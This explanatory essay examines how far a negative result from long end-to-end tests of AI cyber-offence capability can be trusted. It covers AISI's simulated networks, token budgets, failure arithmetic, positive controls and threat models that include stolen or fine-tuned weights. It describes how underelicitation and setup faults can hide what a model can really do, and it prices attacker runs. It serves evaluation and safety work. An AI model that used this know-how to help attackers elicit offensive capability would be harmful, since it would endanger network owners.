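# How far to trust a negative result from a long end-to-end test of dangerous AI capabilities

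## What an end-to-end run tests and what a negative result claims

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm if someone wanted it to, for instance by breaking into a company's network. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside bodies run others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often tests models before launch. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release and what protections it needs.

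The older kind of test is the component task, a short, separately scored exercise that tests one skill a harmful operation would need. In cybersecurity, this is usually a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), which the model passes only if it finds a weakness in a small target system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, testing skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

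An end-to-end run is one attempt by an AI agent at a whole simulated operation, from its starting point to the final objective. Evaluators added such runs because real attacks chain together dozens of steps over hours or weeks, while even the hardest CTFs test skills in isolation. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Irregular, starts from the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from errors they caused. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. These failures seem to suggest the opposite, since a model that passes every single task but cannot combine them looks more dangerous on component scores than it is. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that AISI also moved from public CTFs to purpose-built simulations because the CTFs were unrealistic and too simple,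 and poorly represented the monitoring a defender would have in place. Some developers now report both kinds of test. OpenAI's safety document for its model GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, has sections on CTFs, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities and a simulated network.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Evaluators turn it into an agent with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model its objective and a description of the tools. The model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command in a sealed test environment, adds the output to the transcript and calls the model again.

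The run continues until the agent reaches the objective, declares that it has finished or given up, or uses up its token budget, or until a rule in the setup stops it. The token budget is the total text the agent may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how much test scores depend on such settings. In its main experiment, which covered mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge, a run ended early if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. Where the agent had tools, the software also cut off any command after 180 seconds and returned an error.

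The transcript of a long run outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. In the same experiment, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the transcript with a summary written by the model. This process, called context compaction, lets the run continue, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it saved a copy somewhere.

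### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known end-to-end exercise is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, it has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole chain.

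The network is an easy target compared with real networks. Nobody defends it while the agent works, it lacks defensive tools that companies often have, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, so it skips the first stage of a real intrusion.

For each model, AISI reports how many attempts reached the end and how many of the 32 steps the model completed on average. The average makes it possible to compare models that never finish. The agent sees no running score. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, the scaffold's only feedback was whether the agent had completed the whole task.

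However, an agent that gets stuck partway through a chain never reaches the later steps, so a count of completed steps doesn't show how it would have done on them. AISI ran into this problem with a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which covers operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections.

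### From "it did not finish" to "it cannot"

In April 2026 AISI reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. It never reached the end in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. This result describes ten runs of one model in one scaffold. A negative result, in the sense that matters for safety decisions, is the much larger claim that the model could not carry out the operation under any setup a real attacker might use, with the failure to finish offered as evidence. AISI did not make that claim, and it expected scores on its simulations to keep rising with larger budgets.

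The inference holds only if nothing incidental explains the failures. Five incidental causes come up again and again:

- The scaffold may be too weak. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute acknowledged that the simple scaffold it uses for component tasks, together with a cap on tokens, lowers success rates and understates what models can do.
- The budget may be too small. Under that cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect record on one of AISI's six longest component tasks. It solved the task on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap.
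- There may have been too few attempts. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in an example protocol of March 2024 that success can vary widely between runs even with identical agents and prompts. When Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, it did so in three attempts out of ten, so an evaluator who made a single attempt would more likely than not have recorded a failure.
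- A tool or some part of the test environment may have broken. AISI's latest simulation, Zero Energy, supplies a small example. An infrastructure problem cut short one run by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported. AISI kept that run apart from the 11 that went to completion, all of them successful. A careless count would have made it a failure of the model.
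- The run may have stopped too early, because a timeout or a limit on the number of turns ended it, or because the agent wrongly declared itself done. McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can appear to level off for this reason alone.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts and tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts or training. Underelicitation happens when evaluators do too little of this and so measure less ability than a realistic attacker could bring out of the same model.

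A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. One genuine completion shows that the model can complete the simulated operation, whatever the faults of the scaffold. AISI could fairly say that its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). To conclude from a failure that the model lacks the capability, we need a separate argument that it would have failed with a better setup too.

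Zero Energy also produced a negative result. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not solve it in any attempt. The Astra runs make Sol's failure more credible, because they prove that the simulation is solvable and that a success would have registered. They don't show that Sol would still have failed with a better-suited scaffold or more tokens. AISI listed better scaffolding, bigger budgets and a human steering the agent as possible ways to improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

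Published summaries do not always distinguish the two claims. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by TechInformed, stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. This statement was based on observations of agents in particular setups, where they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Because of the word "reliably", three completions in ten would not refute it. The Astra models' unbroken record on Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with the statement as a general claim about AI systems, at least where no one is defending the network, but that record does not settle whether the statement was true of the models that existed when the report appeared.

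### Who is using the model

The claim that an AI model is "able" to do something is incomplete without a specified user. A threat model states who would misuse the AI model and what access, skill, money and time they would have. The same AI model can be harmless under one threat model and dangerous under another.

The first case is a person with an ordinary account, who gets the model with its safeguards switched on and works with whatever software the developer sells. RAND, an American research organisation, tested people in roughly this position and gave AI tools to half of them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that nearly all participants failed the harder end-to-end attack chains, with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. By June 2026, novices with AI were doing better, at least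 on component tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users without cyber expertise could solve CTFs that had been very difficult for participants who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. They needed only to install Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent. The models had also improved in the meantime, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the scaffold, but it shows how quickly a finding about "novices with AI" can become outdated when the product around the model changes.

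A well-funded group can buy longer runs and more of them, and can pay engineers to build a scaffold for the job. McFadyen and colleagues say that results at very large budgets are informative about what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. The sums may be smaller than "well-funded" suggests. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000, which many individuals could afford. But they could not ordinarily buy the version that AISI tested, which had its cyber safeguards disabled.

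Someone who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, faces even fewer limits. They can train the model further on the harmful task, remove its tendency to refuse, and run it where no developer is watching. The threat model in METR's protocol includes a human who steals the weights and then prompts or fine-tunes the model to do harm. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI's reporting, put the lag between the best models and openly released ones at four to six months, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

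Whether a negative result is good enough therefore depends on what it is used for. Ten failed runs in a standard scaffold are of some use in judging what a lone user might do with a standard agent, but of very little use in judging what a group might do if it could spend a month training the same model on the task.

### What a wrong answer costs

Under METR's protocol, a capability score could govern four decisions: whether a developer may safely keep the weights at all, given the risk of theft, and whether it may use the model internally, deploy it, or build a more powerful successor. For each, the developer sets a threshold in advance and adjusts the measured score upwards for abilities that later training or better elicitation might bring out. A score above the threshold calls for protective measures.

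If a negative result is wrong, the developer leaves weights under ordinary security when they need strong protection against theft, or releases a model without the safeguards that its real abilities call for. The developer can add safeguards to a hosted model after discovering the error, but it cannot recall published weights. For this reason, METR says that a decision to publish has to allow for further training that others might do.

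A false positive wastes time and money. METR suggested that developers should often respond to a worrying score by pausing to build better tests, "rather than taking expensive action to mitigate risks that might not be present". It considered a month-long pause reasonable and aimed to keep each evaluation under $2 million. Ten evaluations a year would then cost up to $20 million, and METR thought that a much higher bill might start to burden the smallest frontier developers. Delay also keeps useful models from defenders, since models that can attack networks can also help defend them. METR also warned that a developer that replaces its tests after a bad score will be under pressure to build new ones that give the result it wants.

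On balance, METR recommended very conservative thresholds because developers can feasibly pause to gather more information. The argument is strongest for irreversible steps such as publishing weights, and weaker where the pause is long or the evidence of danger comes from a network that nobody defends. METR is similarly cautious about borderline scores. If a developer's safety case requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the developer must run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it addresses only chance variation between runs. A weak scaffold lowers the scores on all runs, so more runs would narrow the interval around a figure that is too low.

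## Why incidental failures weigh more on long runs: the arithmetic

A fault in the test setup that has little effect on a short task can ruin a long one. Suppose the model has the skill for every step of an operation, but each step carries a small chance h that an incidental fault ends the attempt, such as a tool hanging or the compacted transcript omitting a password the agent needs later. If h is the same at every step and the faults are independent, the probability that no such fault ends a run of n steps is (1 − h)^n.

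The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. The table shows how a fully capable model would score on a one-step component task and on a 32-step chain.

| Incidental failure chance per step | One-step task | 32-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 72% |
| 3% | 97% | 38% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% |

An evaluator would hardly notice a 5% fault rate on component tasks, because the model still passes 95% of them, but the same rate per step prevents four in five completions of the chain. The values of h here are illustrative, but a few per cent per step is plausible. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for a human expert works out at about 38 minutes per step, which is plenty of time for something to go wrong.

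Few models would succeed every time even with a perfect setup, and incidental faults lower their success rate further. Suppose a model would finish the chain in 80% of runs if the setup were perfect. With a 5% per-step fault rate, it finishes about 15% of runs, and ten attempts would all fail about one time in five. With a 10% rate, it finishes under 3%, and ten attempts would all fail about three times in four. When all ten fail, the evaluator would report a negative result for a model that can usually finish the chain.

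*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing about 138. So a repair to the setup that raises per-step accuracy by half a percentage point, a change too small for any short test to detect, can double the length of the tasks that the agent completes half the time.

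### When agents recover, and when errors breed errors

The formula assumes that any fault is fatal, but real agents often notice and fix errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its faults, the chance of a fatal fault at each step falls from h to h(1 − r). With a 10% fault rate per step, an agent that repairs 80% of its faults raises its chance of surviving 32 steps from 3% to 52%.

Such repairs are common in successful runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a manual classification of successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In 39% to 44% of these successes, depending on the version of the agent, an error occurred and the agent diagnosed and repaired it. These figures don't estimate r, because the classification left out the unsuccessful runs, which contain the errors that agents failed to repair.

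An agent may also find another route. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) describes an agent that had to re-send a message through a graphical interface. It tried a long press on the wrong screen, moved to the right one, found that the long press still did nothing, and then retyped the message. An agent is more likely to succeed in a simulation with alternative routes than in one with a single chain of steps. If two independent routes each offer a 19% chance of success, and the agent has the budget to try both, its overall chance is 35%.

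Agents are least able to recover from the faults that matter most here. An agent can correct a mistyped command, but it cannot raise its own token budget or restore a simulated machine that has crashed.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which draws on about 2,500 agent runs, starts from the premise that one early error compounds across the steps that depend on it. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this idea under controlled conditions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, supplied one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The prompt contained all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the models only had to carry it out. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant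 accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept it above 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, including for larger models. It did not drop for Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is some reassurance about the constant-rate assumption for current agents, which generally do reason first. But an agent that has damaged the network it is working in must continue in that damaged network, whereas a model can ignore a wrong total in its transcript and add up again.

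### Ord's half-life model

The number of steps in an operation depends on how someone divides it up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured length by the time a human would need. METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and success fell as the tasks got longer. Ord found that a very simple model fit the decline well, in which each agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task.

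In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with time to failure, this chance is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of success decays exponentially with task length, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with half-life T completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), so doubling the task length squares the success rate. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which makes the half-life formula a continuous form of the step-survival formula.

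In this model, hazards from different causes add up. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours and half of its hazard comes from incidental faults in the setup. Removing those faults doubles the half-life to 20 hours. Success then rises from 98.9% to 99.4% on a 10-minute task, and from 25% to 50% on a 20-hour task such as The Last Ones.

If the hazard is constant, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that across models the 80% length was four to six times shorter than the 50% length, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times.

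In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if this parameter is 1 and falls if it is below 1. Every model had a value below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value of about 0.37. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The change makes a large difference for tasks much longer than an agent's half-life. At four times the half-life, a constant hazard gives 6% success, while a Weibull value of 0.6 gives about 20%.

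However, Hamilton also found that METR's original logistic curve fitted about as well, and warned that the data cannot separate a task's length from its difficulty. This second problem is serious because pooling easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even when each task's hazard is constant, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% hazard per step and the other half 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at the first step. After 32 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average has fallen to 1.4%.

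Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the kind of curve METR fits can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and can rule out a constant one only if success falls steeply enough with task length. Zhao therefore also used repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises within the task, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. In the earlier of two data releases, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for five leading models. In the later release, the result depended on the source of the human completion times, and the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

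Zhao's results rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. A rising hazard could also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. So it is unsettled whether (1 − h)^n is too high or too low, and a constant rate remains a defensible working assumption. These analyses all describe total failures without separating incidental ones from real ones, so an evaluator has to estimate the incidental share in some other way.

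### What a row of failures can rule out

If faults occur independently in each run, more attempts will eventually get past them, so the strength of a negative result depends on the number of attempts. If a model's true success rate per run in a given setup is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

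| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

These bounds are loose when evaluators make only a few attempts, as they usually do on long runs. McFadyen and colleagues reused data in which each model had five attempts at The Last Ones. Five failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on the same network are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. A model with a true success rate of 30%, which matches Mythos Preview's record there, would fail all five attempts about one time in six.

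Whether 26% is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try. An attacker with one attempt would succeed at most about a quarter of the time. With three independent attempts that upper bound rises to 59%, and with ten it rises to 95%. A series of failures is therefore useful evidence about attackers who get far fewer attempts than the evaluator made, but weak evidence about those who get a similar number.

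Under the step-survival formula, incidental faults make long runs harder to complete. With a 10% fault rate per step, a fully able model needs 86 attempts at a 32-step chain for a 95% chance of completing it at least once, compared with two attempts at a one-step task.

### Faults that every attempt shares

The bound applies to the success rate in the setup that the evaluator used, and a single fault in that setup can make every attempt fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, if the test environment lacks a program that one step requires, every attempt fails at that step, however many there are. Every attempt also counts as a failure if a time limit kills a slow but necessary command, if the token budget is too small for any complete run, or if the scoring software cannot recognise a success.

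For example, an evaluator might start with even odds that a model is able to complete an operation, where "able" means that it succeeds in 30% of runs in a sound setup. There is also a 30% chance that the setup has a fault that blocks every attempt. If the model is unable, ten attempts will all fail. If it is able, they can all fail either because the setup is faulty, with probability 0.30, or because the setup is sound and the model is unlucky ten times, with probability 0.70 × 0.7^10, or about 0.02. The total is 0.32. By Bayes' rule, ten failures lower the evaluator's belief that the model is able from 50% to 0.32/1.32, or 24%.

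| Failed attempts | Belief in ability, 30% setup risk | Belief in ability, 5% setup risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 42% |
| 5 | 29% | 17% |
| 10 | 24% | 7% |
| Without limit | 23% | 5% |

After ten failed attempts, the evaluator can learn almost nothing from more runs with this setup. Even endless further failures would lower the belief that the model is capable by only one percentage point, because bad luck is already an unlikely explanation. If the model is capable, there is a 94% chance that the setup is to blame, and only work on the setup can reveal this. Cutting the setup risk to 5% would lower the belief to 7% with the same ten runs.

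The starting probability matters too. An evaluator who has seen the model do well on component tasks might begin 80% confident that it has the dangerous capability. Ten failures would then lower that confidence to 56% if the setup risk is 30%, and to 24% if it is 5%.

A longer chain is also more likely to contain a permanent fault, because each added step could have one. If each of 32 steps has a 1.1% chance of being impassable because of the setup, the whole chain has a 30% chance of being impassable, while a component task that tests one of these steps has only a 1.1% chance. To reduce the risk for the whole chain to 5%, the evaluator would have to reduce the risk per step to about 0.16%.

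METR's data give a hint of how often such faults occur in practice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated runs in which one AI attempts the same task several times. If the length of the task fixed the chance of success and the runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of these sets should have been unanimous, with all successes or all failures. In fact 83% were. An extra attempt at the same task is therefore partly redundant, and their statistical model gives it less weight. Broken setups could contribute to this excess, but so could differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, since a model will always fail a task that is beyond it. The data therefore don't show how often a broken setup is the reason that attempts agree.

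Zhao's comparison is more relevant. Runs that start together share infrastructure, so a temporary fault should make them agree with each other more than runs from different batches do. Zhao found no clear excess of agreement, but the test was weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the effect only 5% to 13% of the time. It also cannot detect a fault present in every batch, such as an unsuitable scaffold, which is the kind that does the most harm to a negative result.

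### Positive controls

Laboratory scientists deal with this problem by running a positive control. Before they conclude that a sample contains none of a substance, they test another sample that is known to contain it. If the instrument doesn't detect the substance in that sample, they can't trust the negative result. The equivalent for an end-to-end run is a task that the model is known to be able to do, with a similar length and similar tools. If the model completes it, this shows that the setup can support a long run to the end and record a success.

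A control lowers the setup risk more if it would expose more of the possible faults. If the risk again starts at 30% and the model reliably passes the control when the setup is sound, passing a control that would catch half of the blocking faults lowers the risk to 18%. The belief that the model has the ability, after ten failed attempts, is then 17% instead of 24%. To lower the risk to 5%, the control has to catch 88% of the blocking faults.

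A short control will not meet that demanding standard. A simple CTF run in the same environment shows that the tools start and the network connection works. But it never fills the context window, so it cannot show whether context compaction loses vital information, and it finishes long before a time limit or token budget could matter.

A stronger model can also serve as a control by completing the same simulation, as the two Astra models did for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. This doesn't show that the scaffold works for the weaker model, because a tool-calling format that suits one model may cause errors in another. If the weaker model completes a harmless task of equal length, that shows it can use the scaffold. The two controls detect different faults, so an evaluator with the resources for both should run both.

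The control for a 20-hour operation should be a 20-hour task that the model can already do, but there may be no such task for a model near the limit of its abilities. The evaluator then has to use a shorter control, and should put the remaining setup risk well above 5%. If the model fails the control, the evaluator again has to work out whether the model or the setup was at fault, but the failure is easier to investigate and share because the task is harmless.

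### The rival explanation: skills that do not combine

Long runs may also fail because the model cannot combine its skills. This would be a real limit on its capabilities, and better test engineering would not remove it.

Irregular built CyScenarioBench around this idea. The benchmark has three levels. A task tests a single skill. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker could take and what each requires. A campaign is a full operation with several possible paths. At the upper levels, the model has to decide what to do next, keep track of what it has learned and change course when a path is blocked. Irregular records failures such as losing track of the operation, choosing the wrong branch and making plans that lead to a dead end. In its view, these failures often determine whether an attack succeeds, so evaluators who fixed every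 tool would still see many runs fail.

Irregular's own results fit this account. In its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the hardest single-skill tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, but long attack chains remained an effective barrier. Models wrote correct commands but struggled to keep track of the whole network. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found a similar gap, with about 70% success on security knowledge and 20% to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence contests.

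A gap of this size does not prove much by itself, though. Success rates multiply across steps, so a model that gets 95% of single steps right will complete only 19% of 32-step chains, even if it combines the steps perfectly. This happens whether the other 5% are real errors or faults in the setup. To support the claim that the model has trouble combining steps, chain scores would have to be lower than multiplication predicts.

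The best evidence of that kind comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened tasks in controlled ways and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and the control of simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's own mistakes did not add to it. As tasks grew longer, errors of planning and memory, such as forgetting a constraint given at the start, came to dominate the failures. A constant rate of setup faults per step would not obviously explain this shift.

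But this result fits partly under each of the two explanations. Wang and colleagues class memory limits as flaws in the engineered agent, which includes the software around the model. They propose better methods for planning, memory and control during the run, since larger models alone would not be enough. A skilled attacker could build these things. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify most of the failures. On 40 runs that experts had also labeled, the model agreed well with the experts, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

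Irregular's position is similarly mixed. It wrote in late 2025 that the main obstacles seemed to lie in how models were connected to tools and workflows, and it acknowledges that CyScenarioBench has not fully explored how run-time settings affect performance. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* states that models can now chain single tasks into full operations. Whatever held the 2025 models back was overcome quickly, as one would expect if much of it was an engineering problem, but better models could also explain the change.

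Evaluators can do more than wait for the next model. Several observations would separate the explanations for a given model and test.

| Observation | If incidental faults dominate | If the model cannot combine skills |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a step within the chain, from a correct starting state, compared with the same step alone | About equal, apart from setup faults | Lower within the chain |
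| Same number of steps, but each depends more on earlier results | Little change | Success falls |
| Better memory tools, a larger budget or a repaired environment | Success rises clearly | Success changes little |
| Harmless chains of similar length and structure, in a setup that other models complete | The model completes them | The model fails them too |

The first comparison requires enough complete runs and an estimate of success at each stage, which evaluators can get by starting runs from saved intermediate states. If the component scores predict a 19% success rate for the whole chain, ten failures in a row would still occur 12% of the time, so they would not show that the true rate is lower than predicted. Thirty in a row would occur less than 0.2% of the time. But a common-cause fault would produce the same record, so the evaluator needs a positive control before attributing the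 failures to the model.

Wang and colleagues offer a starting point for the second comparison. They lengthen some tasks by adding steps that the agent cannot skip, and others by bundling independent tasks together. Zhao proposes a similar way to measure hazards, which is to run the same task repeatedly, cut off at several lengths, and insert errors to see whether the agent recovers.

On the third, the evidence so far leans towards incidental causes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its simulated networks kept rising with the computing power allowed per attempt, with no sign of a plateau. If the agents were firmly unable to combine skills, their performance should have levelled off. But a larger budget would not supply a missing program, so this finding bears only on failures caused by too little computing power.

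A model's inability to combine skills also protects only against users who rely on the model to combine them. Irregular notes that experts mostly use AI to speed up work they direct themselves. If such a user can supply the plan and keep track of the network, a model that fails every end-to-end run on its own may still be able to do most of the work.

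## Experiments on token budgets and number of attempts

A small budget is the easiest incidental cause of failure to test for, because the evaluator can raise the budget and rerun the task. McFadyen and colleagues, who all work at AISI, did this on seven benchmarks.

The main part of their experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six worked in the same simple scaffold. Three of the benchmarks are stateful, meaning the agent uses tools in an environment that keeps the effects of its earlier actions. These are TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics). Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and HealthBench (medical questions) are stateless, so the model answers questions without tools. The researchers also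 reused AISI's data on ten models that attempted 71 CTFs and five that attempted The Last Ones.

The models had far larger token budgets than most evaluators allow. Each attempt had 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the CTFs and 100 million on The Last Ones, with context compaction. On the main benchmarks, the model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try something different. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it received no feedback on its answers. In the other five, it was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The cyber data contain five attempts per task, all with feedback.

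The researchers used these runs to draw capability curves, which plot measured success against the compute allowed per attempt. On a pass/fail task, an attempt scores 0 until the token count at which the agent first succeeds, and 1 from then on. The curve is the average over all attempts. One long run therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget. The curve can never fall, because an attempt still counts as a success if the agent finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one.

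| Benchmark | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains were small on the two software benchmarks, where evaluators already allow millions of tokens, and much larger on two of the three benchmarks with smaller token budgets. The gains varied a lot around these averages. On FrontierMath, the spread was almost as large as the average gain, and the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

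### Plateaus and newer models

The researchers decided whether a curve had levelled off by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They called the curve a plateau if the score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this standard, none of the six models tested on TerminalBench and none of the ten tested on the CTFs had reached a plateau. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high number of completed steps. The standard is strict on The Last Ones. One extra step in one of the five 32-step attempts raises the average by 0.6 percentage points, so a plateau means that no attempt gained even one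 step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The researchers traced such differences between generations to three components. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks that contain more than one task, and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens on only four of the six.

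Newer models are therefore better mainly at using a large token budget, and an evaluator who keeps the same small budget over the years will miss a growing share of what they can do. On the CTFs, almost without exception, the newer the model, the more steeply its success rate rose with extra tokens. However, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

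### What larger budgets changed on cyber tasks

AISI and Irregular had looked for the same effect in March 2026 in their private cyber tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models usually levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so extra budget mostly didn't help. This began to change in November 2025. The two organisations ran older and newer models with much larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both generations improved, but the newer models improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

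AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A single attempt was still cheap, averaging about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, with the most expensive under $60. Irregular paid from under $1 per run on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The total cost grows because a good estimate takes many tasks and repeated attempts. AISI's samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but it warns that they were too small to measure success rates precisely.

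The most important result for end-to-end runs is in the July post, which reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On this evidence, a thousand runs of the simulation capped at 20 million tokens would all have failed because of the cap.

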